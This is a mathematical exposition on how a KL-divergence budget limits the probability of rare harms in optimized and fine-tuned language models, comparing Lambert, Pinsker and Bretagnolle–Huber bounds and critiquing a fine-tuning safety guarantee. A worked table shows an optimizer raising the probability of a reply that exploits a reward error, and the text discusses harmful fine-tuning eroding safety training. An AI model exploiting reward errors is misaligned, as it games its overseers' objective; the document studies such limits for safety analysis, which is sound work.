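The one-line bound is very loose when the budget is small. At p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 0.001, it gives 0.050, over 200 times the exact value of about 0.00023. At K = 0, Q must equal P, so q* is 10⁻⁶, but the bound still gives 0.050.

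The bound is loose here because it replaces h(q) with ln 2. The binary entropy reaches ln 2 only at q = 1/2, and at q = 0.00023 it is about 0.002. When K is only 0.001, the replacement adds an error of about 0.69 to the numerator, which is far larger than K and h(q) combined. Gerchinovitz and colleagues consider the bound essentially optimal, but they are concerned with applications where K/ln(1/p) is not close to zero, so an extra ln 2/ln(1/p) matters little.

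For small budgets it is better to simplify only the part of the binary KL that concerns safe outputs. The inequality ln x ≥ 1 − 1/x, which proved the log-sum inequality, gives

(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≥ (1 − q) − (1 − p) = p − q.

So every Q within the budget satisfies

q ln(q/p) − q + p ≤ K.

Now let u = q/p be the amplification, and divide by p. The condition becomes u ln u − u + 1 ≤ K/p. The left side is zero at u = 1 and rises from there, so the largest allowed u makes the two sides equal:

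u (ln u − 1) = K/p − 1.

Elementary functions can't solve this equation, but the Lambert function W can. For a number x, W(x) is the number w for which w·eʷ = x, and most numerical software includes it. If we set w = ln u − 1, then u = e^(1+w), and the equation turns into w·eʷ = (K/p − 1)/e. Hence

q ≤ p · exp( 1 + W( (K/p − 1)/e ) ).

When K is below p, the argument of W is negative, so two values of w satisfy the definition. The larger value is the correct one, and software returns it by default as the "principal branch".

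At p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 0.001 this bound gives 0.000226, which agrees with the exact value to three digits. Here are both formulas for the same base rate and several budgets:

| Budget K (nats) | Exact q* | One-line bound | Lambert bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000226 | 0.050 | 0.000226 |
| 0.1 | 0.0119 | 0.057 | 0.0119 |
| 1 | 0.0951 | 0.123 | 0.0955 |
| 5 | 0.411 | 0.412 | 0.419 |
| 10 | 0.763 | 0.774 | 0.795 |

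The Lambert bound is better when q* is small, because ln(1 − q) is then close to −q. The one-line bound is tightest around q* = 1/2, where the binary entropy equals ln 2. Both are valid for every budget, so one can compute both and use the smaller. Both reach 1 before the budget reaches ln(1/p), the threshold at which harm can be certain. The one-line bound reaches 1 at 0.69 nats below that threshold.

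The Lambert bound limits how many times more likely harm can become, and this limit depends only on the ratio K/p. If the budget K equals p, the limit is e, or about 2.7. It is 8.2 when K is ten times p, 226 when K is a thousand times p, and about 95,500 when K is a million times p. To guarantee that the probability of a rare harm no more than doubles, the budget has to be about 0.39p or less, which is 0.39 millionths of a nat for a one-in-a-million harm. When K is far below p, the increase q* − p is about √(2Kp). This agrees with the small-budget formula for graded harm, since the variance of a rare yes/no event is close to p.

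Even with a small budget, the bound depends on p roughly logarithmically when K is well above p. Except at K = p, we can rewrite the Lambert bound as (K − p)/W(x), where x = (K/p − 1)/e as before. For large x, W(x) grows slightly more slowly than ln x. The logarithm of K/p therefore roughly replaces the logarithm of 1/p, and because it is smaller when K is small, it reduces the bound less. With K = 0.001, reducing p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ lowers the bound from 0.000226 to 0.0000955, a factor of 2.4.

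### Choosing a base rate or a budget

A developer who starts from the largest acceptable harm probability, ε, needs a base rate p below ε with d(ε‖p) ≥ K. The inequality behind the Lambert bound turns this into an explicit condition on the base rate that is always sufficient:

p ≤ (ε/e) · e^(−K/ε).

The target ε appears in the denominator of an exponent, so the required base rate falls very quickly as ε shrinks. For a budget of 1 nat, the base rate must fall from 1.8 in a million for ε = 0.1, as found earlier, to near 10⁻⁴⁶ for ε = 0.01 and near 10⁻⁴³⁸ for ε = 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the number of zeros in the base rate by eight to ten.

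No experiment could confirm a base rate of 10⁻⁴⁶, because even a model that had given a billion responses every second since the Big Bang would have produced only about 4 × 10²⁶. Establishing such a rate would require an argument about how the model works, and nobody has one for a large neural network. Yet an ε of 0.01 is a lenient target, since it allows one harmful response in every hundred.

The one-line bound overstates how small the base rate must be. Solved for the base rate, it says that an event with probability q under Q must have probability at least e^(−(K + ln 2)/q) under P. Gerchinovitz and colleagues use the inequality in this direction to prove that certain rare events, such as an unusually high average in a long series of coin flips, can't be too rare. If we used it to set the base rate for K = 1 and ε = 0.01, we would need a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁴, which is 27 orders of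 magnitude stricter than necessary. Small differences in a bound on q become enormous differences in p, so the design calculation should use the exact condition or the explicit one above. No refinement could permit a base rate above e^(−K/ε), here 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, because the lower bound on q* shows that such a rate always fails.

Aigner-Horev and colleagues encounter the same exponential when studying how many training examples a classifier needs to keep its error rate below ε even after the data distribution shifts. The number grows as a power of 1/ε for the divergences they treat in full, but they suspect that no power may be enough for KL, and they leave the question open. Their suspicion is plausible because keeping the error below ε after the shift requires an error rate before the shift that is exponentially small in 1/ε, and checking for such rare errors takes very many examples.

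The other way to meet a target is to accept the base rate and shrink the budget. Suppose that p is one in a billion and the developer wants to guarantee that the optimized model causes harm at most once in a million responses. Although this target allows a thousandfold increase over the base rate, the largest budget that guarantees it is only d(10⁻⁶‖10⁻⁹), or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

For comparison, best-of-2 sampling is about the mildest selection anyone would bother with, and Mroueh's formula puts its KL divergence at up to 0.19 nats, some 33,000 times the allowed budget. (Its limit on the density ratio keeps it from more than doubling the probability of any harm, but the KL divergence alone doesn't show this.)

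A safer base model does little to raise the allowed KL budget. If p were one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, the budget would rise to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ nats, a little over twice as much. The budget that guarantees a harm rate of at most ε can never exceed ε ln(1/p). To guarantee a harm rate of one in a million with a budget of one nat, p would need to have more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point.

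A KL budget large enough for useful optimization, on the order of a nat or more, can guarantee that the probability of harm stays below one half or one tenth if the base rate is low enough. But it can guarantee a harm rate close to what developers want from a deployed system only if the base rate is too low for anyone to check.

### Zero and almost zero

If harm is impossible under P, however, then q = 0 for every finite budget K, no matter how large.

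For a fixed budget, q* approaches zero continuously as p does, and it is exactly zero at p = 0. But it falls so slowly that it can be non-negligible even when p is tiny. With a budget of 1 nat and a base probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, q* is 0.0045, or about once in 220 responses.

If the base rate p is 10⁻⁷, a million test responses will most likely contain no harm, so the test probably won't distinguish this p from zero. But with a KL budget of K = 1, the permitted harm probability is 0.079 when p is 10⁻⁷ and zero when p is zero. Never having seen the base model produce a harm is therefore a poor reason to treat that harm as impossible.

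A softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero, but one can set probabilities to zero afterward. The comment on the one-in-a-trillion harm suggests letting the powerful model choose only among the most likely actions that together make up 98% of the safe model's probability, much as many language models already sample only from their more probable tokens. Actions outside the cutoff then have probability zero, however large the KL budget. This works for harms that need at least one very improbable step, but a cutoff on single tokens would still allow a harmful text made up entirely of fairly probable tokens, even if the text as a whole is extremely improbable.

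Harms that consist of one specific long text, like the verbatim copying that He and colleagues try to prevent, normally have very small positive probabilities under the safe model. Suppose the safe model has never seen a certain passage of 100 tokens and would on average give each correct next token a probability of about 1/20. Its probability of producing the whole passage is then around 10⁻¹³⁰, and making the copy certain would take 300 nats. A budget of 10 nats for the response keeps the probability of copying below 3.4%, whereas the same budget allows 76% for a one-in-a-million harm. Still, 3.4% is high for something that the safe model would never do in practice. The protection also weakens as the definition of copying widens. If lightly edited versions of the passage count too, p is the sum of the probabilities of all the versions. For a broad category like "instructions that help someone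 build a weapon", the sum includes so many different texts that a value near 10⁻¹³⁰ is implausible.

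## Pinsker's inequality as a harm bound

A better-known bound than any of those so far needs only a square root. By Pinsker's inequality, every Q within the budget satisfies

q ≤ p + √(K/2).

Pinsker's inequality gives the same bound, √(K/2), on the increase in every event's probability, so the bound can be computed from the budget alone. With K = 0.0002 nats, no event's probability rises by more than one percentage point. This guarantee is useful for a harm with a base rate of 20%, but for a one-in-a-million harm it permits a ten-thousandfold increase, while the exact bound permits a 63-fold increase.

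### The proof, and when the bound is nearly exact

Hold q fixed and let the second argument of the binary KL, t, move from p up to q. The divergence d(q‖t) then falls from d(q‖p) to zero, and its slope at t is −(q − t)/(t(1 − t)). Adding up the whole fall gives

d(q‖p) = ∫ from p to q of (q − t)/(t(1 − t)) dt.

The product t(1 − t) is never more than 1/4, the value it takes at t = 1/2. Dividing by it therefore multiplies q − t by at least 4, so

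d(q‖p) ≥ ∫ from p to q of 4(q − t) dt = 2(q − p)².

The left side is at most K, and solving for q gives the bound. The same argument limits how far an event's probability can fall. Applying both limits to the event on which P and Q differ most gives the usual form of Pinsker's inequality, that the total variation distance is at most √(K/2). Seldin states it for the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which is twice the total variation distance, so the constant looks different.

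Pinsker's bound is close to exact when t(1 − t) stays near 1/4 for all t between p and q, which happens when p is near 1/2 and the budget is small. At p = 0.5 and K = 0.02, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.6, and the exact q* is 0.5997. The bound is closest to q* when p is slightly below 1/2, because the factor q − t gives more weight to values of t near p.

With larger budgets the bound stops being useful. It reaches 1 when K = 2(1 − p)², so from 2 nats upward it never excludes certain harm, whatever the base rate. At p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 2, q* is still only 0.18. (For budgets this large, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a bound that stays below 1.)

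### What total variation leaves out

For rare harms, Pinsker's bound is loose even at small budgets. At p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 0.02, it limits the probability of harm to 0.1, but the exact maximum q* is about 0.0029, roughly 35 times lower.

Most of the loss in Pinsker's bound comes from small values of t in the integral. When t is one in a million, 1/(t(1 − t)) is about a million, and the proof replaces it with 4. With q = 0.0029, values of t below 0.0001 contribute about two thirds of the 0.02 nats, but only about a millionth of a nat in Pinsker's proof. The proof therefore leaves out most of the KL divergence needed to make a rare event more likely.

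Pinsker's inequality turns the KL budget into a limit on total variation distance, which then limits how much the probability of harm can rise. That limit is the same however small p is, so the resulting bound never falls below √(K/2). A budget set this way can therefore be much smaller than necessary. For the developer who wanted to guarantee that a one-in-a-billion harm stayed at or below one in a million, the exact calculation allowed 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats. Pinsker's inequality allows only 2 × 10⁻¹² nats, about three million times less.

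A sharper inequality between KL and total variation would not help much, and a substantial improvement has to use the base rate. Caprio (2022), in *Refined Pinsker's and reverse Pinsker's inequalities for probability distributions of different dimensions*, reviews bounds on the smallest KL divergence that two distributions at a given total variation distance can have. For a distance v between 0 and 1, a lower bound by Fedotov, Harremoës and Topsøe begins with 2v² + (4/9)v⁴, where the first term is Pinsker's. (Caprio prints the first term as ½v², which fits a distance that runs from 0 to 2.) At K = 0.5, Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to 0.5, and the sharper bound lowers this only to 0.486.

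Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy within a total variation limit makes only optimal actions more likely than they are under the base policy. (An action is optimal if no other action available at that point leads to a higher expected reward.) Suppose the best policy made a suboptimal action more likely. Then some continuation starting with that action would also be more likely than under the base policy. We could move a small amount of probability, η, from this continuation to one made up entirely of optimal actions. Removing η reduces the distance from the base policy by η, and adding it elsewhere increases the distance by at most η. The new policy is therefore still within the limit but earns more reward, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy was the best.

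A small example compares this with a KL limit. Suppose a model has three kinds of reply, one of which exploits an error in the reward. We let the optimizer choose the best distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1, and then the best one within 0.02 nats, the budget for which Pinsker gives the same 0.1:

| Reply | Reward | P | Best Q, distance 0.1 | Best Q, 0.02 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
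| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.835 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.165 |
| Exploit | 1.0 | 0.000001 | 0.100 | 0.0000019 |

Under the total variation limit, the good reply becomes no more likely, even though its reward is nearly the highest, and the exploit becomes 100,000 times more likely. This Q has a KL divergence of 1.06 nats from P, 53 times the budget in the last column. Under the KL limit, the optimizer uses almost all of the budget to make the good reply more likely, because the exploit is so rare that raising its probability much would use too much KL divergence for the reward gained. The exploit's probability less than doubles. If the exploit's reward were far higher, the optimizer would use the budget on the exploit instead, but it could not raise the probability above 0.0029.

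Pinsker's inequality uses the KL budget only to bound total variation, which is the part of the KL guarantee that protects least against errors in the highest reward values.

### Two ways to bring back the base rate

Both repairs below keep the quadratic form of Pinsker's inequality but let its constant depend on p or q.

Ordentlich and Weinberger found the best constant for each base rate in 2005, and Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof. They divide the binary KL by (q − p)² and look for the q that makes the ratio smallest. By the integral formula, the ratio is half of a weighted average of 1/(t(1 − t)) over the range from p to q. This function is convex and symmetric about 1/2, and the ratio turns out to be smallest when the range is symmetric too, at q = 1 − p. Its value there is

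φ(p) = ln((1 − p)/p) / (1 − 2p),

with φ(1/2) = 2. So for every Q within the budget,

q ≤ p + √(K/φ(p)).

At p = 1/2 this is Pinsker's inequality. For small p, φ(p) is close to ln(1/p), so the permitted increase shrinks like √(K/ln(1/p)) as harm gets rarer, instead of staying at √(K/2). Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a simpler version that replaces φ(p) with the larger of ln(1/p) and 2. They describe it as an interpolation between Pinsker's and Fano's inequalities, since it remains informative at p = 1/2, unlike the one-line logarithmic bound.

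No larger constant works for all q, because the inequality holds with equality at q = 1 − p. For a rare harm, the bound is therefore exact when harm is almost certain, which takes a budget of 13.8 nats at p = 10⁻⁶. At smaller budgets the bound is loose, because the true q* shrinks roughly like K/ln(1/p), while the bound shrinks roughly like the square root of that ratio, which is larger than the ratio itself when the ratio is below 1.

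The constant φ must also be the one for the harm event. A bound on the total variation distance has to use the smallest φ over all events. A language model's outputs nearly always include some event with probability close to 1/2, where φ is 2, so this general bound hardly improves on Pinsker's inequality.

The other repair works best for very small budgets. For t between p and q, 1/(t(1 − t)) is at least 1/t, which is at least 1/q. Putting 1/q into the integral gives

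d(q‖p) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q).

Setting the right side to at most K and solving the quadratic gives the relative bound,

q ≤ p + K + √(K² + 2pK).

When K is far below the base rate p, the permitted increase is about √(2pK), which agrees with the exact bound. When K is far above p, the relative bound is about 2K and hardly depends on p.

Seldin gives a slightly stronger inequality, which adds (q − p)²/(2(1 − p)) to the right side. The same integral proves it, because 1/(t(1 − t)) equals 1/t + 1/(1 − t). Seldin uses the bound p + √(2pK) + 2K, which is a little looser than the solution of the quadratic. The relative bound also holds for his problem of bounding an unknown rate from an observed one, where the arguments of the binary KL are swapped.

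For a one-in-a-million harm, the bounds compare as follows (a dash means that the bound is above 1):

| Budget K (nats) | Exact q* | Pinsker | Ordentlich–Weinberger | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.001 | 0.00023 | 0.022 | 0.0085 | 0.0020 |
| 0.02 | 0.0029 | 0.100 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
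| 1 | 0.095 | 0.707 | 0.269 | – |
| 10 | 0.763 | – | 0.851 | – |

The relative bound suits budgets comparable to or smaller than the base rate, such as when the goal is to guarantee that a rare harm at most doubles. It is tighter than Pinsker whenever its value is below 1/4. The Ordentlich–Weinberger bound is useful for harms that are fairly common but have a probability below one half. At p = 0.3 and K = 0.1, the exact value is 0.515. The Ordentlich–Weinberger bound gives 0.517, Pinsker gives 0.524, and the relative bound gives 0.665.

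The Lambert bound is a better choice than either repair for calculating the risk of a rare harm. It comes from the same integral with 1/t in place of 1/(t(1 − t)). The relative bound then weakens 1/t to 1/q, so it is never tighter than the Lambert bound. At p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 1, even the one-line logarithmic bound gives 0.123, less than half the Ordentlich–Weinberger figure. The repairs are mainly useful in proofs, where a quadratic is easier to handle than a Lambert function.

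Pinsker's inequality is also loose when a developer estimates the base harm rate from samples. Seldin shows that with n samples, the binary KL between the observed and the true rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. If 10,000 responses contain no harm and the developer wants 95% confidence, applying Pinsker's inequality to this result gives Hoeffding's inequality, a standard confidence bound, and a base rate of at most 1.2%. Seldin's refined form of Pinsker's inequality gives 0.06%, and solving the binary KL exactly gives 0.03%.

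### A Pinsker guarantee for fine-tuned models

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a bound of this type for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Even a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's safety training. A guardrail model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, therefore scores each training response in short chunks as it unfolds. Where the safety score is high, training teaches the model to imitate the response. Where it is low, training instead penalizes the KL divergence from the original model. The model can then learn from the safe part of a response without learning to imitate the rest.

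The theorem concerns the average probability of a harmful response over some distribution of prompts:

harm after fine-tuning ≤ harm before + √(2ε) + δ.

Here ε is the average KL divergence of the fine-tuned model's complete responses from the original model's, in the direction that limits harm. The last term, δ, is the highest rate at which the guardrail passes a harmful chunk as safe.

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to each prompt and then averages, which bounds the increase in the probability of harm by √(ε/2). The paper loosens this to √(2ε) "for tidiness", which doubles the permitted increase. The guardrail term is also unnecessary. It comes from splitting harmful responses into those the guardrail flags and those it misses, but √(ε/2) already covers both groups together. Without the looser constant and the guardrail term, the theorem is Pinsker's inequality averaged over prompts,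 and it holds for any model with the given ε, however it was trained.

A guarantee that training keeps ε small would be specific to the method. The paper's lemma for this bounds ε by the expected training loss divided by λτ, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty and τ is the smallest value of one minus the safety score over all chunks. If even one chunk has a safety score near 1, τ is close to zero and the lemma allows a very large ε. On GSM8K, a set of harmless mathematics problems that the paper uses as training data, the average score stays near 1 throughout. The lemma also assumes that the divergence on the training texts, which enters the loss, equals the divergence on texts that the fine-tuned model writes, which ε must bound.

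The experiments measure safety directly. GPT-4o judged the responses of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to two sets of harmful requests, HEx-PHI and AdvBench, after fine-tuning on a dataset made up entirely of harmful examples:

| Model | Safe on HEx-PHI | Safe on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Discarding examples that the guardrail flags | 56.4% | 79.2% |
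| The proposed method | 72.1% | 89.4% |

The theorem does not explain these strong results. On HEx-PHI, harm rose by 3.3 percentage points under the proposed method. For √(2ε) alone to guarantee an increase that small, ε would have to be below 0.0006 nats for a whole response. But the measured rates, taken at face value, imply a larger ε, because going from 24.5% to 27.9% harmful requires at least d(0.279‖0.245), or about 0.003 nats. At that divergence, the theorem's KL term permits an increase of 7.6 points. The real ε could be much larger, since this lower bound counts only the change in how often harm occurs.

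The original model already answered a quarter of the HEx-PHI requests harmfully, so harm is common enough here that Pinsker's bound is close to the exact one. At that base rate and ε = 0.02, the exact bound is 0.335 and Pinsker's is 0.346, but the looser constant raises Pinsker's to 0.445. On ordinary prompts, where harm might occur once in a million responses, most of the looseness would come from the floor of Pinsker's inequality.

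A developer also can't use the theorem to choose λ, and has to measure the harm rate of the trained model instead. According to the paper, the KL term shrinks with stronger KL regularization, which suggests choosing a large λ. But in one ablation with a benign user's data, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 lowered the share of safe responses on HEx-PHI from 85.5% to 71.2%, below the original model's 75.5%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives an upper limit.

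## The Bretagnolle–Huber bound for large budgets

Two distributions with a finite KL divergence always overlap, but from 2 nats upward Pinsker's inequality can no longer show this. An inequality that Bretagnolle and Huber proved in 1978 can show it at any budget. For every Q within the budget,

q ≤ p + √(1 − e^(−K)).

Like Pinsker's √(K/2), the Bretagnolle–Huber expression √(1 − e^(−K)) bounds the total variation distance. It stays below 1 however large K is, with a value of 0.930 at 2 nats and 0.99998 at 10 nats.

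Many texts give a weaker form, which follows because √(1 − x) is at most 1 − x/2:

P(H) + Q(not H) ≥ ½e^(−K).

In *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, Canonne (2022) sees no advantage in the weak form, since its usual proof also gives the stronger one. When K = 0, the two distributions are identical, but the weak form still allows an event's probability to differ by up to one half. For large budgets, the two forms give nearly the same bound, and the weak one is easier to interpret.

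### A limit on telling the distributions apart

Suppose an observer sees one output and has to guess whether it came from P or Q. One rule is to guess Q if the output is harmful and P otherwise. This rule errs with probability P(H) when the source is P, and with probability Q(not H) when the source is Q. The weak form implies that these two probabilities sum to at least ½e^(−K). Since H can be any set of outputs, the same lower bound holds for every rule. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states the inequality as a bound on the observer's overall error probability, which is at least ¼e^(−K) if P and Q are equally likely to be the source. At 10 nats, this bound is about one in 88,000.

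If harm almost never happened under P and almost always happened under Q, checking whether an output is harmful would distinguish P from Q almost perfectly. The KL budget limits how well any test can do this, so Q must still produce some safe outputs, though possibly not many. With p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 10, Bretagnolle–Huber guarantees only one safe output in 46,000, while the exact bound guarantees about 24%.

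Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, extends the inequality to an observer who starts with an opinion. If the observer initially gives Q a probability of w, the probability of error e satisfies

e(1 − e) ≥ w(1 − w)·e^(−K).

For example, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a provider has swapped its model for another, with a KL divergence of 1 nat between them. Always guessing "not swapped" is wrong 1% of the time. By this inequality, an auditor who sees a single response can't get the error rate below 0.37%.

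### The proof

Let v be the total variation distance between P and Q. The overlap of the distributions is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of each output's two probabilities, and it equals 1 − v. The larger probabilities add up to 1 + v, because the two sums total 2. The overlap is often more convenient than v when the distributions are almost separate. Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, use overlap instead of total variation distance to estimate an average from data of which an adversary may have corrupted almost half.

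The proof has two steps. The first uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which for non-negative numbers says that (Σ√(ab))² is at most Σa times Σb. Let a be the smaller and b the larger of P(y) and Q(y). Their product is P(y)Q(y), so

( Σ √(P(y)Q(y)) )² ≤ (1 − v)(1 + v) = 1 − v².

The second step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. We can write √(P(y)Q(y)) as Q(y) times √(P(y)/Q(y)), so the sum on the left is an average under Q:

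Σ √(P(y)Q(y)) = average under Q of e^(½ ln(P(y)/Q(y))) ≥ e^(−½D(Q‖P)).

Squaring this and combining it with the first step gives e^(−D(Q‖P)) ≤ 1 − v². Since D(Q‖P) is at most K, v is at most √(1 − e^(−K)). The same bound holds for q − p, which is at most v.

Canonne also reports a proof by Hao-Chung Cheng that starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, as the dual form of the exact bound does. Cheng multiplies each output's base probability by its density ratio or by 1, whichever is smaller. These weights depend on where P and Q differ rather than on which outputs are harmful, so the result is a bound on total variation.

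### Where the proof loses

The Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact when, for some fixed r, the density ratio of every output is either r or 1/r. The Jensen step is exact when the density ratio is the same for every output that Q can produce, which means that Q is P restricted to some set A and rescaled.

The two steps are both exact only when P and Q are identical or don't overlap at all, so they can't both be exact at a finite positive divergence. If Q is P restricted to A, then P(A) = e^(−D(Q‖P)), which is strictly between 0 and 1 at such a divergence. P can then produce outputs outside A that Q can't, and for these the smaller of the two probabilities is zero while the larger is positive. Inside A both are positive. The larger probability is therefore not a fixed multiple of the smaller, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is strict.

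For small budgets, the loss can come entirely from the Jensen step. One example is a pair of coins that land heads with probability 0.45 and 0.55. Their density ratio is 0.55/0.45 for heads and the reciprocal for tails, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact. The formula for such pairs in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* gives a divergence of 0.0201 nats. The true total variation distance is 0.1, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by 0.1002 and Bretagnolle–Huber by 0.141. As the coins get closer to fair, the ratio of the Bretagnolle–Huber bound to the true distance tends to √2. Canonne shows that the Bretagnolle–Huber bound on total variation is at most √2 times Pinsker's at every budget.

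A budget of K nats is just enough to make harm certain when p = e^(−K) and Q is P conditioned on H. The increase q − p is then 1 − e^(−K), which is e^(−K) short of 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality guarantees a shortfall of at least 1 − √(1 − e^(−K)), which is about half as much when K is large. At 10 nats, the true shortfall is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the guaranteed one is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. The Cauchy–Schwarz step of the proof loses this factor of nearly 2, while the Jensen step is exact in this case.

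A better proof could recover this factor of 2 but no more. *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound* (Koolen, 2020) derives the tightest possible upper bound on total variation in terms of the KL divergence alone, by reducing the problem to two outcomes and solving a one-dimensional minimization numerically. At 10 nats, that bound is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ below 1, the same as in the example. Even this bound therefore allows a one-in-a-million harm to reach a probability of 0.99995, while the exact maximum under the same budget is 0.763.

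### A better constant

Gerchinovitz and colleagues raise the constant ½ in the weak form to e^(−1/e), or about 0.692. Translated into the letters used here, their result is

q ≤ p + 1 − e^(−1/e)·e^(−K).

The proof works directly with the binary KL, which we can write as

−d(q‖p) = q ln(p/q) − (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The function x ln(x/(1 − p)) is never lower than −(1 − p)/e, so the last term adds at most 1/e. For the other term, the exponential function is convex, so e^(q ln(p/q)) is at most q·(p/q) + (1 − q), which is 1 + p − q. Together these give

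e^(−d(q‖p)) ≤ e^(1/e)·(1 + p − q),

and rearranging gives the result.

The new bound is tighter than the square-root form only above about 0.22 nats. Pinsker's inequality is tighter than both until about 1.34 nats, so the new constant helps only beyond that point. A larger constant may be possible, but not one above 0.84, because with p = 0.32 and q = 0.68, the binary KL is 0.271 and 1 + p − q is only 0.84 times e^(−0.271).

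Vajda's older inequality, from 1970, is a little tighter than the square-root form at every budget. Sason compares the two at 4 nats, where Bretagnolle–Huber guarantees an overlap of at least 0.0092 and Vajda's inequality guarantees 0.0135. The improved constant gives 0.0127, and the smallest possible overlap, from Koolen's formula, is 0.0183. Solving Vajda's inequality for the total variation distance requires the Lambert function, so Sason and Canonne prefer Bretagnolle–Huber because it is easier to work with.

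### Why a rarer harm does not help

Total variation distance is symmetric, so the Bretagnolle–Huber bound also holds when K limits D(P‖Q) instead of D(Q‖P). This explains much of the bound's weakness for rare harms.

Suppose D(P‖Q) is limited to K, where P is the base model and Q is the system. The system could replace a fraction 1 − e^(−K) of the base model's responses with harmful ones and leave the rest unchanged. Every output then keeps at least e^(−K) of its base probability, so D(P‖Q) is at most K. With K = 1, at least 63% of responses are harmful, however rare harm was under P. Any bound on the probability of harm that holds for both directions of the KL divergence must therefore be at least 1 − e^(−K).

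Sason generalizes the inequality in a way that gets very close to this floor. For any γ of at least 1, let x = q − γp. Then

(1 − x)(1 + x/γ) ≥ e^(−K).

Setting γ = 1 gives Bretagnolle–Huber. A larger γ gives the base harm rate more weight, which loosens the bound only slightly when p is tiny, but it also brings the second factor closer to 1, which tightens the bound. At p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 1, γ = 500 lowers the bound on q from 0.795 to 0.633. This restates the result about opinionated observers, and it too holds for both directions of the KL divergence.

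To get lower, a bound has to use the fact that the budget limits D(Q‖P) in particular. Sason quotes such a bound from earlier work with Verdú. For every γ above 1,

q ≤ γp + c·K,

where c is the smallest constant that works for that γ. In the same example, γ = 8,328 gives c = 0.0872 and a bound of 0.0955, close to the exact 0.0951. This is also the value of the Lambert bound derived earlier, and not by coincidence. If we plot the Lambert bound against K, each γ gives a straight line that touches the curve at one point and lies above it elsewhere. Choosing the best γ for each budget recovers the Lambert bound exactly.

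### Choosing a bound

According to Sason, Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound on total variation when the KL divergence is below 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above that. At 1.594 nats, both bounds are 0.893.

For a harm with a small base rate p, Bretagnolle–Huber gives a value below 1 until the budget K reaches about ln(1/(2p)), which is 0.69 nats short of ln(1/p), the budget at which harm can be certain. A value below 1 can still be too weak to be useful. At p = 10⁻⁶ and K = 13, Bretagnolle–Huber guarantees that only one response in 7.7 million is safe, while the exact bound guarantees that 4.6% are. The one-line logarithmic bound stays below 1 over practically the same range of budgets. The Ordentlich–Weinberger bound is lower than Bretagnolle–Huber whenever the latter is below 1, whatever the base rate. A developer who knows p therefore never needs Bretagnolle–Huber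 to bound the probability of a particular harm.

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is much more useful in proofs about how much data a test needs. Canonne gives the example of telling a fair coin from a biased one. Suppose the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, and we want to be wrong at most one time in a million, whichever coin we have. Each independent toss adds 0.0204 nats to the total KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality shows that we need at least 98 tosses. It can't show that we need more, even for a smaller error rate, because it gives no information once the total passes 2 nats. Bretagnolle–Huber shows that we need at least 609, and this minimum keeps growing with the logarithm of the inverse of the allowed error rate.

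For a harm with a base rate of one in a million, the main bounds give these values (a dash means that the bound is above 1):

| Budget K (nats) | Exact q* | One-line logarithmic bound | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.057 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.123 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.412 | – | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.774 | – | 0.99998 |

If the base rate p is known, the exact value is the one to report. The one-line bound is a shortcut for large budgets, and the Lambert bound for small ones. Total variation bounds are useful when p is unknown or when one statement has to cover every event, but they limit only the increase q − p. Among them, Pinsker's inequality is better up to 1.34 nats, and Gerchinovitz and colleagues' version of the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is better above that.

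## Budgets spread over tokens, prompts and repeated use

A KL budget for a language model may be set per token, per response, as an average over prompts or for the system's entire lifetime. The probability of harm it permits depends heavily on which of these is meant.

### From tokens to whole responses

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm of the density ratio is therefore a sum with one term per token. Averaging this sum under Q gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

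D(Q‖P) = average under Q of Σₜ D( Q(token t | text so far) ‖ P(token t | text so far) ).

The divergence of the whole response is the expected sum of the per-token divergences when the text before each token is sampled from Q. A developer who measures per-token divergences on other texts, such as training data, may get a different total.

Training software often reports the average KL divergence per token, which makes a shift look small. Raising one token's probability from 50% to 60% takes about 0.02 nats. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens, which is enough for a harm starting at one in a million to reach a probability of 0.763. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 20 nats, which places no limit on the probability of that harm. To keep a 500-token response within 1 nat, the per-token average has to be 0.002 nats or less.

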